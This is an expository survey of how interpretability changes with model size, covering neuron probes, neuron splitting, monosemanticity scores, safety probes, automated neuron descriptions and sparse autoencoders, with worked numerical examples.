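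Gurnee and colleagues could not find a small set of neurons for some concepts. Probes needed about 1,024 neurons to recognise false statements with 90 percent accuracy, and the researchers suspected that even these probes were detecting unexpected endings rather than falsehood. A failed search is also weak evidence that no such set exists. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about its own search for groups of neurons that produce a behaviour together. The data may contain too few relevant examples, or the method may overlook the right neurons or fail to group them.

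Mueller and colleagues also tried to change concepts by strengthening the entry in their learned dictionaries that best matched each one. Most entries were sensitive to only one of the four concepts, but strengthening the best match for one concept often changed the others too.

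## Why a concept can be easier to find in a small model

All seven Pythia models learned from the same text in the same order, so Gurnee and colleagues could check whether a concept takes more or fewer neurons as a model grows. For each feature, they trained probes in every layer of every model, cutting the number of neurons in steps from 256 to one. They kept the score from the best layer and averaged the scores within each of their ten collections of features. On average, probes on larger models needed fewer neurons to reach the same score, so representational sparsity rose with size.

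Collections of features varied widely around the average. Programming languages and facts about people gained dedicated neurons as the models grew. The representations of parts of speech and two-word phrases hardly changed, which surprised the researchers. The smallest models had the sparsest representations of some of the simplest properties of written text. Individual features changed less regularly than the averages, and some gained or lost a neuron that detected them well from one size to the next for no obvious reason.

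The method slightly favours large models. The smallest Pythia model has six layers and 12,288 neurons, and the largest has 32 layers and 524,288 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues picked the best layer by its score on the test examples, so a model with more layers had more chances to score well by luck. This should have raised scores with size for every feature, so the flat and falling curves are harder to dismiss as effects of the method than the rising ones.

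### Features too rare for a small model

Gurnee and colleagues explain the rising curves with the quantization model of scaling, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had proposed shortly before. It assumes that a network's abilities come in indivisible units, each of which the network has either learned or not. A unit might be a fact, a skill or a small algorithm. Networks learn the most useful units first, and the $k$-th unit helps with a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. If a network has learned the first $n$ units, the loss it could still remove comes from all the others:

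$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\alpha\, n^{\alpha}}.$$

If every unit takes the same number of parameters, the number of units, $n$, grows in proportion to the size of the network. The loss then falls as a smooth power law, even though the network learns each unit all at once.

Michaud and colleagues built a task on which this happens. Each input contains a string of 100 bits and a label that selects one of 500 puzzles. To solve a puzzle, the network has to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in the string is odd or even. They set $\alpha$ to 0.4, so the first puzzle came up about 630 times as often as the hundredth. As they widened the network from 10 to 500 neurons, the average loss fell smoothly, but the network went from failing a given puzzle to solving it within a narrow range of widths. It solved the puzzles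 roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single unit. On most tokens, the loss fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on many units at once. This is possible but hard to test, because almost any gradual curve could be the sum of many small steps.

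If the theory is right, it explains two of the patterns in the probing results. Parts of speech help with predictions in every sentence, so even the 70-million-parameter model learns them, and a larger model improves on it only a little. Knowing that a particular person was a baseball player rarely helps, so a small model may not have learned it, and then no search of its neurons will find it.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested this idea by controlling how often a task appeared. They began with small networks that learned 32 tasks through one shared layer. They proved that the best layer of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is its strength within a task multiplied by the frequency of that task. Suppose one task makes up 10 percent of the data and another 0.25 percent, and that in both tasks the features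 have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The sixth feature of the common task has a utility of 0.1/36, or about 0.0028, while the strongest feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.0025. The layer therefore keeps six features of the common task before it keeps any of the rare one. Training the networks for ten times as long did not help them learn the rare tasks.

This is partly because training on common tasks erases what the network has just learned about rare ones. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time, then presented all the missed examples in one large batch, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to keep improving.

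They then trained OLMo language models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. In one task, the model was given two of 100 arbitrary tokens and had to identify which came first in an order it could learn only from examples. Only the larger models learned this task when examples were rare, and their activations contained more of the direction that encodes the order. Making the examples more frequent had much the same effect as making the model larger. A concept missing from a small general model may therefore be present in an equally small model trained on text where it is common.

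### Splitting one neuron into several

Some text features were sparser in the smallest models, which learning more features cannot explain. Gurnee and colleagues suggest neuron splitting as the reason. Their example is a feature for tokens written entirely in capital letters. A token might be in capitals because it is an abbreviation, the name of a constant in a Python program or part of a shouted message. A small model might have a single neuron for all such tokens, while a larger model has enough neurons to represent each reason separately and may then not need the general one.

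Suppose that the larger model has five such neurons, and each responds to a fifth of the capitalised tokens and to nothing else. The best single neuron has perfect precision, but its recall is only 0.2, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.2}{1 + 0.2} = 0.33.$$

This score is very low. If a quarter of the test tokens were in capitals, labelling every token as capitals would score 0.4. Yet the larger model represents more than the small one, since it distinguishes the reasons for the capitals as well as the capitals themselves.

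A probe that uses $k$ of $m$ equally common fine neurons scores $2k/(k+m)$, so its score rises as it gets more neurons. The table compares the five fine neurons with a single coarse neuron from a small model. The coarse neuron has a precision and recall of 0.9, and we assume that no other neuron in the small model improves the probe's score.

| Neurons in the probe | $F_1$ in the small model | $F_1$ in the large model |
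|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A researcher who compares single neurons would conclude that the concept had almost vanished from the larger model, while one who allows five neurons would conclude that it had become clearer. Splitting lowers the single-neuron score less when one reason for capitalisation is much more common than the others. If a single fine neuron covered 60 percent of the capitalised tokens, it would score 0.75 alone.

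Gurnee and colleagues did not follow any neuron from one model to the next, so it is still a guess that these features split. They propose testing this by predicting the activation of a coarse neuron in a small model from the summed activations of a few neurons in a larger one. If the coarse neuron has split, the sum should closely match its activation, and usually only one of the larger model's neurons should fire on a given token, as with their neurons for different kinds of athlete.

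The decline in the probe results could also occur without any splitting. Whether a token is in capitals depends on the token alone, so its embedding already contains that information before any neuron fires. Gurnee and colleagues give this as the reason they found no dedicated neurons for prefixes and suffixes. A larger model also has a wider residual stream, so later layers might read such a property directly from it with little interference. There would then be less need for neurons to represent capitals, and the probes would show the same decline. This explanation is an inference, but the published curves fit it about as well as they fit splitting.

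If splitting does happen, it also makes labelled datasets harder to reuse. The label "written in capitals" may fit a neuron in the 70-million-parameter model but no neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where a neuron would match "constant in a Python program" almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a dataset made for models of one size may work poorly for models of another size.

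### The French neuron at two sizes

A neuron in a larger model can also detect a concept very well but have little effect on the model's performance. Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron to zero and measured the model's loss on French text, which rose by 8 percent on average in the 70-million-parameter model but only 0.2 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but this is roughly what we would expect if the number of neurons that handle French grew in proportion to the total number of neurons.

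As with the neurons for facts about people, the larger model may have redundant neurons or compute the answer elsewhere. Or the French neuron may have split into several neurons that each handle only some French text.

Ablating neurons in groups would help to show whether they are redundant or have divided the work. If several neurons are redundant, removing any one does little damage, but removing all of them does far more than the sum of the separate effects. If they have divided the work, removing each one should affect a different kind of French text, and the separate effects should roughly add up to the effect of removing them all. Gurnee and colleagues removed one neuron at a time, so their figures fit either explanation.

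A probe finds a good French neuron in both models. Someone who ablated neurons one at a time and looked for a clear rise in the loss would easily find the one in the small model but might well miss the one in the large model.

### Do monosemantic neurons dwindle?

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) interpret the French neuron differently in *Learning from Emergence*. They repeated the ablation on Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and again found that it did less damage in larger models. They took this as a hint that monosemantic neurons become rarer as models grow, and proposed that this decline helps explain why larger models perform better.

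In all three models, removing the French neuron hurt predictions of French text far more than predictions of other languages, so its role seems to have become smaller without becoming broader. The ablation therefore does not show that the neurons became less monosemantic, since a neuron can respond only to French even if the model can easily do without it.

Wang and colleagues also introduced a score, later called the Monosemanticity Score, that needs no labelled data. If a neuron has activation $z$ on some input, and its activations on earlier inputs have mean $\bar z$ and variance $S^2$, the score is

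$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar z)^2}{S^2}.$$

It is high when the activation is far from the neuron's usual value. The idea is that a monosemantic neuron should stay near its average most of the time and move sharply away from it when its feature appears.

In a larger study, *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) measured this score in Pythia models of six sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested 1,000 randomly chosen neurons from each model on three of Gurnee and colleagues' collections, each with nine labels: human languages, programming languages and sources of documents. For each neuron, they found the label with the highest average score, then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the scores on inputs with that label to the scores on all inputs. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it runs from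 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap.

The statistic fell as the models grew. Wang and colleagues also looked at the most unusual 2 percent of activations in a layer and found that, in the larger models, a larger share came from inputs outside the neuron's best label. They concluded that larger models are more polysemantic.

Both measurements depend on the nine labels, however. If a ninth of the passages are in French, a neuron that fires on all of them and no others has a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.89. A neuron that fires only on French passages about food is just as monosemantic, but if those make up a tenth of the French passages, its statistic is only 0.09, because it doesn't fire on the rest. If larger models have more neurons for such narrow features, the statistic will fall even if no neuron takes on a second meaning. A neuron for a subject that never comes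 up in the collection will also score poorly.

The score measures how unusual an activation is, not what the unusual inputs have in common. If a neuron is either on or off and fires on one input in a hundred, its score whenever it fires is 99, whether those inputs are all French or a random assortment. Wang and colleagues checked the score against neurons that sparse probes had selected. Those neurons mostly scored much higher on their own feature than on other inputs, and higher than random neurons did on their best labels. So the score is useful for identifying neurons that match one of the labels, but that doesn't make a low score evidence that a neuron is polysemantic.

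Choosing neurons at random also measures something different from choosing the best neuron for each concept. If every Pythia model had exactly one perfect neuron for each of the nine languages, a random sample of 1,000 neurons would contain 0.7 of these on average in the smallest model and 0.02 in the largest. The typical neuron would seem less related to language as the models grew, but the best neuron for French would detect it equally well at every size. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the number of monosemantic neurons likewise kept rising after their share of all neurons had started to fall.

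Wang and colleagues' results on code point in this direction. In the 70-million-parameter model, even the ten best neurons for programming languages had low F1 scores, and that model's results on code broke the general trend. Wang and colleagues suspect a fault in the probes or the dataset. The dataset is uneven, since 21 of the 37 neurons with an F1 above 0.9 were for Python and none were for HTML or XML. But Gurnee and colleagues also found weak code neurons in the smallest model when they reported that programming languages gain dedicated neurons as models get larger.

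The two groups may therefore both be right. Larger models may have better neurons for some concepts, while a smaller share of their neurons match any given short list of concepts. I inferred this from how the methods work, and neither group reports it as a result. The typical neuron in a large model may also have more meanings, but checking this would require knowing what each of the 1,000 neurons responds to.

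### Probes that read the whole layer

Splitting and redundancy are problems for methods that use only a few neurons. A linear probe can combine all the neurons in a layer, so if splitting and redundancy were the only changes, concepts should be no harder to read in larger models. Early results suggested that they become easier to read. Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, found that linear probes recovered the locations of places and the dates of events more accurately in larger Llama-2 models.

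The most systematic evidence comes from Wu and Wei's *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026). They trained probes on 20 models from five families to detect six things, including false statements, harmful requests and jailbreaks, using from 32 to a million labelled examples. The examples came in closely matched pairs, such as a true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and a false one that he served in the Marine Corps. Wu and Wei measured a probe's error as 1 minus its AUC, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

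With a million labels, the error on true and false statements of a probe that reads every layer at every token fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 in the largest (72 billion). The error followed a power law, $E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, so each doubling in size cut it by about 14 percent. In the other four model families, each doubling cut the probe's error by 7 to 24 percent. The error of a simple linear probe on one layer followed the same kind of law.

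Larger models also needed fewer labels. With $D$ labels, the error was approximately

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}.$$

With 1,000 labels, this gives an error of 0.44 in the smallest model, barely better than guessing, and about 0.18 in the largest. A researcher with a small dataset could easily conclude that the small model does not represent truth at all.

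By contrast, when Gurnee and colleagues searched for individual neurons, they found no small set that recognised false statements. A property can therefore be spread over many neurons and still become steadily easier to read as models grow.

The improvement has several possible causes. Features interfere less with each other in wider layers. Larger models have also learned more facts, and a model that never learned where Bruce Darnell served cannot separate the two statements, however clearly it represents truth in general. The probes also have more weights to fit in wider models. The single-layer probe, for example, has one weight per dimension, or 3,584 in the seven-billion-parameter model. Running the same probes on untrained models of each width would show how much the extra weights contribute.

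A more restricted probe gives a similar result, which suggests that larger probes are not the whole explanation. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, looked for a direction that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the final-layer activations for each kind of sentence and used the difference between the two averages as the direction, with no further training. They fitted the direction on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 datasets that each cover one grammatical construction. They counted the direction as successful on a dataset if it clearly beat one fitted to shuffled labels.

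The direction succeeded on 13.4 percent of the datasets in the smallest Pythia model and on 94.0 percent in a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. Size predicted success better than any other factor Li and Kim considered. All 25 models, including the smallest, gave higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair more often than chance. In the smallest models, comparing these probabilities identified the grammatical sentence up to 13 percentage points more often than the probe did, while in the largest models the probe did slightly better. So the small models used grammatical distinctions that the probe could not find along a single direction.

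Li and Kim also fitted directions to one construction at a time and tested them on others. These directions were most specific to their own construction in the small and medium-sized models and generalized more widely in larger ones. This is roughly the opposite of neuron splitting. As a model grows, its individual neurons may come to represent narrower features while a single direction through the whole layer captures a broader one.

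Not every concept gets steadily easier to read as models grow. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes on a middle layer of the Pythia models to recover an association given in the prompt. Accuracy was close to chance at 160 and 410 million parameters, and between 0.65 and 0.71 in models with a billion or more, where it did not keep rising with size. This pattern looks more like a unit that a model either has or hasn't learned than like gradual improvement along a power law.

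*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) found no consistent trend with model size when probing for misconceptions about mathematics in six models with 2.6 to 9.2 billion parameters. The probes had F1 scores between 0.33 and 0.39. They did best on the largest model, but did worse on the models with seven to eight billion parameters than on those with two to three billion. The comparison is imperfect because the three largest models ran with weights rounded to four bits, which may have made their activations less precise. Probes for whether the answer would be correct improved more clearly with size, from 0.575 in the smallest model to 0.706 in the largest.

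A probe may read a concept well using a direction that has little influence on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested how well linear maps recover relations between a concept and its broader category. In Llama models with three and eight billion parameters, the maps recovered the relations and gave directions that changed the models' word predictions. In a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, the maps often recovered the relations reasonably well, but the directions had only a weak effect on its predictions. These models differ in family as well as size, so size may not explain the difference.

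## How well single units can be described as networks grow

Researchers can start with a neuron, or a unit in a vision model, rather than with a concept, as a probe does. They show someone some of the inputs that activate it, then test whether that person can predict which other inputs will activate it. This test needs no list of labels, so it covers units whose features nobody thought to look for. If researchers choose the units at random, it also shows how easy a typical unit is to understand.

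### Guessing which image activates a unit

Larger vision models might be expected to have clearer units because they have more units, and so less need to mix features. More training data might also help, since models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they use some of the same features. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most were trained on about a million photographs from ImageNet, and two on 400 million images from LAION.

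The researchers picked 767 units at random. For each one, participants saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then saw two new images and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. Guessing would score 50 percent. About 30 people judged each unit, and the researchers collected more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

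In the easiest version, the two new images were among the ImageNet images with the most extreme activations. Participants chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for all nine models, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. They scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. Scores were no higher for models with more parameters or more training images. When participants saw synthetic images, generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, they did worse on every model, and their scores tended to be lower for the more accurate classifiers.

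The 80 percent figure applies only to extreme activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with new images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Scores fell sharply with natural reference images and almost to chance with synthetic ones. They fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy in the first version were not reliably easy in the later ones. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly, but much less about how it behaves otherwise.

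One possible explanation is that weaker activations come from different features than the strongest ones, as in the toy networks where a neuron had one main feature and several minor ones. Zimmermann and colleagues doubt this because each unit's activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate bump for the images that activate it most. But several features of different strengths could also add up to a smooth curve, so this doesn't rule out a mix of features.

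Comparisons between models are affected by a flaw in the task, which is that participants can sometimes choose correctly by working out what the unit does not respond to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on the vision transformer ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had the higher score in the original study, 83 percent to 80, but it was only 23 points above its new baseline, compared with 27 for ViT-B/32. The original study is therefore good evidence that size did not bring a large improvement, but its small differences between models are weak evidence that one model's units are easier to understand than another's.

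The range of sizes was also narrow, since the largest model had only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. The models differed in architecture as well as size.

### Scoring 835 vision models without people

Human answers are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Call the strongly and weakly activating reference images $E^+$ and $E^-$, and let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity of a new image $q$ to a set $E$. The program calculates

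$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

for both new images, and the probability that it chooses correctly is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big),$$

where $q^+$ is the image that really activates the unit more, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ controls how confident the choices are. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of new images.

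These scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores for individual units. Because only about 30 people judged each unit, even a perfect predictor would reach about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to predict which untested units in two models would be easiest and hardest, and the predictions held when people were shown those units.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet ranking first. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The clearest units were about equally clear in every model. The models differed at the bottom of the range, where some had a large group of units scoring barely above chance. A researcher who needs a few clear units could find them in any of these models, but explaining every unit would be much harder in some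 models than in others.

Zimmermann and colleagues separated the effect of accuracy from that of size by training a ResNet-50 from scratch, which changed its accuracy but not its number of units. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as the model became more accurate. They suggest that the model first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

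Width seems to make units easier to describe. Within the models, relatively wide layers had higher scores, as we would expect if having more units let each one specialise. The correlation was 0.94 for convolutional and linear layers, but it was calculated from only five group averages, which hide the variation among individual layers. The layers' depth might also explain part of the pattern. If width does cause the higher scores, widening a model's layers should affect its units differently from adding more layers.

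The automated score uses the same two sets of reference images as the human task, so it probably has the same flaw. Colin and colleagues avoided the flaw by asking people to click on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to appear. They tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. People scored 86 on a supervised vision transformer, 80 on a smaller supervised model, and 71 to 80 on four newer general-purpose models the same size as the first. Two supervised models are too few to establish a trend with size, but the comparison between models of equal size shows that training can change the score just as much.

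### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons

For language models, the best-known test uses written descriptions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 excerpts that activate it strongly, with the activation at every token, and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator: given only the explanation and some new text, it predicted the neuron's activation at each token. If the real activations are $a_t$ and the predicted ones are $\hat a_t$, the score is their correlation,

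$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for an explanation that doesn't help.

The lecture notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describe a more demanding score. To compute it, researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measure how much the subject model's output changes, relative to the change caused by using the neuron's average activation instead. A score of 1 means the simulation preserves the output, and 0 means it does no better than the average. This method took too much computation to use widely, and Bills and colleagues found that the correlation was a reasonable substitute.

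Most of the scores were low. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI describes most of these neurons as not very interesting. When the researchers applied the same method to subject models of different sizes, scores fell steeply as the models grew.

OpenAI suggests that this may be because later layers are harder to explain. Within GPT-2 XL, scores fall with depth, and this alone could produce a decline with size. Suppose a neuron's score depended only on its layer, falling steadily from 0.3 in layer 1 to 0 in layer 48. A 12-layer model would then average about 0.26 and a 48-layer model 0.15, even though the first 12 layers scored the same in both. Comparing layers at the same depth would help separate this effect from a change in the neurons themselves.

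The model that writes the explanations may also be part of the problem. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote them, but GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's. If larger models have neurons for subtler features, a model that can describe a small network's neurons may fail on a large network's, even if those are just as specific. Neuron splitting alone should instead make description easier, since a neuron for shouted messages should be simpler to describe than one for capital letters of every kind.

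Some of these scores can also be matched without using the explanation. Neurons fire rarely, so Bills and colleagues often tested explanations on a mixture of random text and text that activates the neuron strongly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined this kind of test for 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. The released files list the five most strongly activating sequences first, and a rule that used only this order scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data and does not claim that GPT-4 used the same cue. Still, a score of 0.2 on this test is weak evidence that an explanation is any good.

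The best score that such a rule can reach depends on how much a neuron's average activation varies between sequences. If that variation changes as models grow, scores could change too, even if the explanations stay equally good. This doesn't overturn the trend with size, and Chen stresses that the results do not show published rankings to be wrong.

### Better directions than neurons

Because many neurons are polysemantic, Bills and colleagues also looked for directions in a layer that are easier to describe than single neurons. They started from a random direction, asked GPT-4 to explain it, and simulated its activations from the explanation. They then adjusted the direction to match the simulated activations more closely, wrote a new explanation, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the directions they found had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. According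 to Atkinson and Feucht, about 98.5 percent of the neurons that the original method explained scored below 0.718.

A layer can therefore contain much that people could describe even when its typical neuron scores low, because neurons may be the wrong unit for studying much of what it contains. Similarly, a larger model's neurons could be harder to describe than a smaller model's, even if its best directions are just as clear.

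The gap between the two averages exaggerates how much better directions can be described than neurons, because the search selected and adjusted directions to get high scores, while the neurons' average includes every neuron. A high score also does not show that GPT-2 XL uses the direction, because adjusting a direction until it matches the activations predicted from a description is much like training a linear probe for the concept described. The search covered only one layer of one model, so it does not show how high-scoring directions change with model size.

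### Automated description in 2026

Simulating a neuron's activation on every token is slow, so many researchers now use a simpler test, in which a language model is given a description of the neuron and predicts which of several passages activate it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that Delphi, EleutherAI's system for such tests, costs about 1/150 as much as OpenAI's method.

In contrast to the decline that Bills and colleagues found, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that neurons were easier to describe in wider dense language models. It tested 100 random neurons in each of several small models. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron, then used the description to sort 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron. In ordinary dense models, accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.605 to 0.667 as the width setting rose from 1 to 4 to 32. Even the highest accuracy is poor, at about 13 passages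 out of 20. Wider layers in vision models also had neurons that were easier to describe. The models that Bills and colleagues studied presumably gained layers as well as width, so both results could be right.

Descriptions can also work far better than this. Tigges and colleagues reached 95 percent accuracy on Qwen neurons. But their result should not be plotted on the same curve as the others, because they used a different describer and an easier comparison, and the model is a mixture of experts. Any of these differences may account for a rise or fall between studies.

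A neuron can respond to more than one kind of text even when its description scores highly. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, although its description scored 0.93. The method divides each neuron into subunits that respond to more specific patterns, and it divided this one into 24. Of two other neurons with mixed responses, one responded to web styling and conversation, and its description scored 0.64. The other responded to chemistry, biology and software, and its description scored 0.79.

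Some newer systems therefore write several descriptions for each neuron. In *NeuronScope* (2026), one language model proposes broad explanations from strongly activating text, a second breaks them into simple parts, a third groups the parts into separate meanings, and a fourth revises each description against the neuron's real activations. Whether a neuron counts as describable then depends on how many descriptions are allowed, much as whether a probe finds a concept depends on whether it can use one neuron or five. A polysemantic neuron in a large model might be hard to describe in one sentence but easy to describe in six.

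### Does interpretability dip, rise and fall again?

Long before most of these measurements, Chris Olah proposed that models become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again as they improve. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which Olah called a "pretty accurate description" of his views. In his view, very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled substitutes. As models approach human performance, their concepts become crisper. Beyond that level, the concepts stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

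The evidence in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* is that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image classifier. InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet, the model that later ranked first among the 835. That fits a peak at GoogLeNet followed by a decline. If so, the decline began with a model that is now far from the strongest, and it is unclear whether alien concepts are the reason. Olah said in the comments that even ordinary vision models have features people don't expect, such as ones for telling dog breeds apart. But the automated score cannot distinguish a unit with an unfamiliar feature from one that mixes several familiar features, because both could score near chance.

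The language-model results fit Olah's curve less well. GPT-2 XL is well below human performance at most tasks, so according to the curve, concepts should become clearer as models grow towards and past its size, but the average neuron became harder to describe. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, identified a gap in its argument, which is that a system can use concepts people would easily understand without those concepts being easy to recover from its parts, just as neuroscientists cannot read a person's familiar concepts from the wiring of the brain. This may explain the mismatch, because these experiments tested single units, while Olah's claim is about concepts.

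Evidence from a much wider range of sizes suggests that the two can diverge. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to five billion. They ran pairs of independently trained models on the same inputs and looked for "Rosetta neurons", pairs of neurons that are each other's closest match across the two models. The number of matches grew roughly as $N^{0.5}$ to $N^{0.7}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many Rosetta neurons, but their share of all neurons is about a fifth as large. Untrained models had few matches and no such trend.

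The Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the other neurons, which grew in number, stayed less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for neurons. In their account, the most useful features have largely dedicated neurons, which match across models because these features are the same in every model. Less useful features share neurons in combinations that differ between models. So Olah may be right that some concepts become crisper even if a randomly chosen neuron becomes harder to describe. But a highly selective neuron isn't necessarily understandable to people, since it could respond to something nobody has a word for.

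The last part of the curve is the hardest to test. Olah expects the concepts of very strong models to take more and more effort to understand, but to remain understandable for some time. But a participant who sees 18 images, or a describer that reads a fixed set of excerpts, makes about the same effort for every unit. Hubinger suspects that the final decline would shrink or disappear if a stronger overseer replaced the unaided person. Bills and colleagues varied the sizes of the describer and the subject model separately. Increasing both together would show whether better describers can keep up with larger subject models.

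## Sparse autoencoders in models up to the size of GPT-4

Bills and colleagues looked for easily described directions in GPT-2 XL by adjusting each direction separately to fit an explanation written by GPT-4. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands or millions of directions together, without labels or explanations. It assumes that a layer's activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, and that only a few features are active on any one input. If both are true, researchers can collect a large sample of activation vectors and look for a set of directions that rebuilds each vector from only a few of them.

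### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries, and let the dictionary have $n$ latents, usually many times $d$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from the active latents:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

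Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects latent $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction. The row and column can differ, so the encoder can avoid picking up other latents whose directions overlap with this one. The vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ is initialized to a typical activation vector, and a negative entry in $b_{\text{enc}}$ acts as a threshold that keeps a latent inactive when the encoder detects it only weakly.

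Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the total activity of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy each neuron into two latents, one for positive values and one for negative. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.

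For example, a layer with two neurons whose activations can be positive or negative could have a dictionary of four latents, one each for French, code, food and law. If French text never contains code, and texts about food are never about law, each of these pairs can use opposite directions.

| Latent | Direction | Reading on $x = (2.0,\ 1.0)$ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 |
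| Food | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 1 |
| Code | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2 | 0 |
| Law | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1 | 0 |

The encoder here uses the same directions as the decoder and has no biases, so each reading is a dot product. Two latents remain active, and the decoder adds their directions, each multiplied by its activation: 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2.0, 1.0). The reconstruction is exact, and the two active latents represent the text as strongly French and somewhat about food.

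Neither neuron shows this alone. The first neuron's activation of 2.0 is the sum of 1.2 from French and 0.8 from food. An English text with a food strength of 2.5 would also produce an activation of 2.0, so no threshold on that neuron separates French from English.

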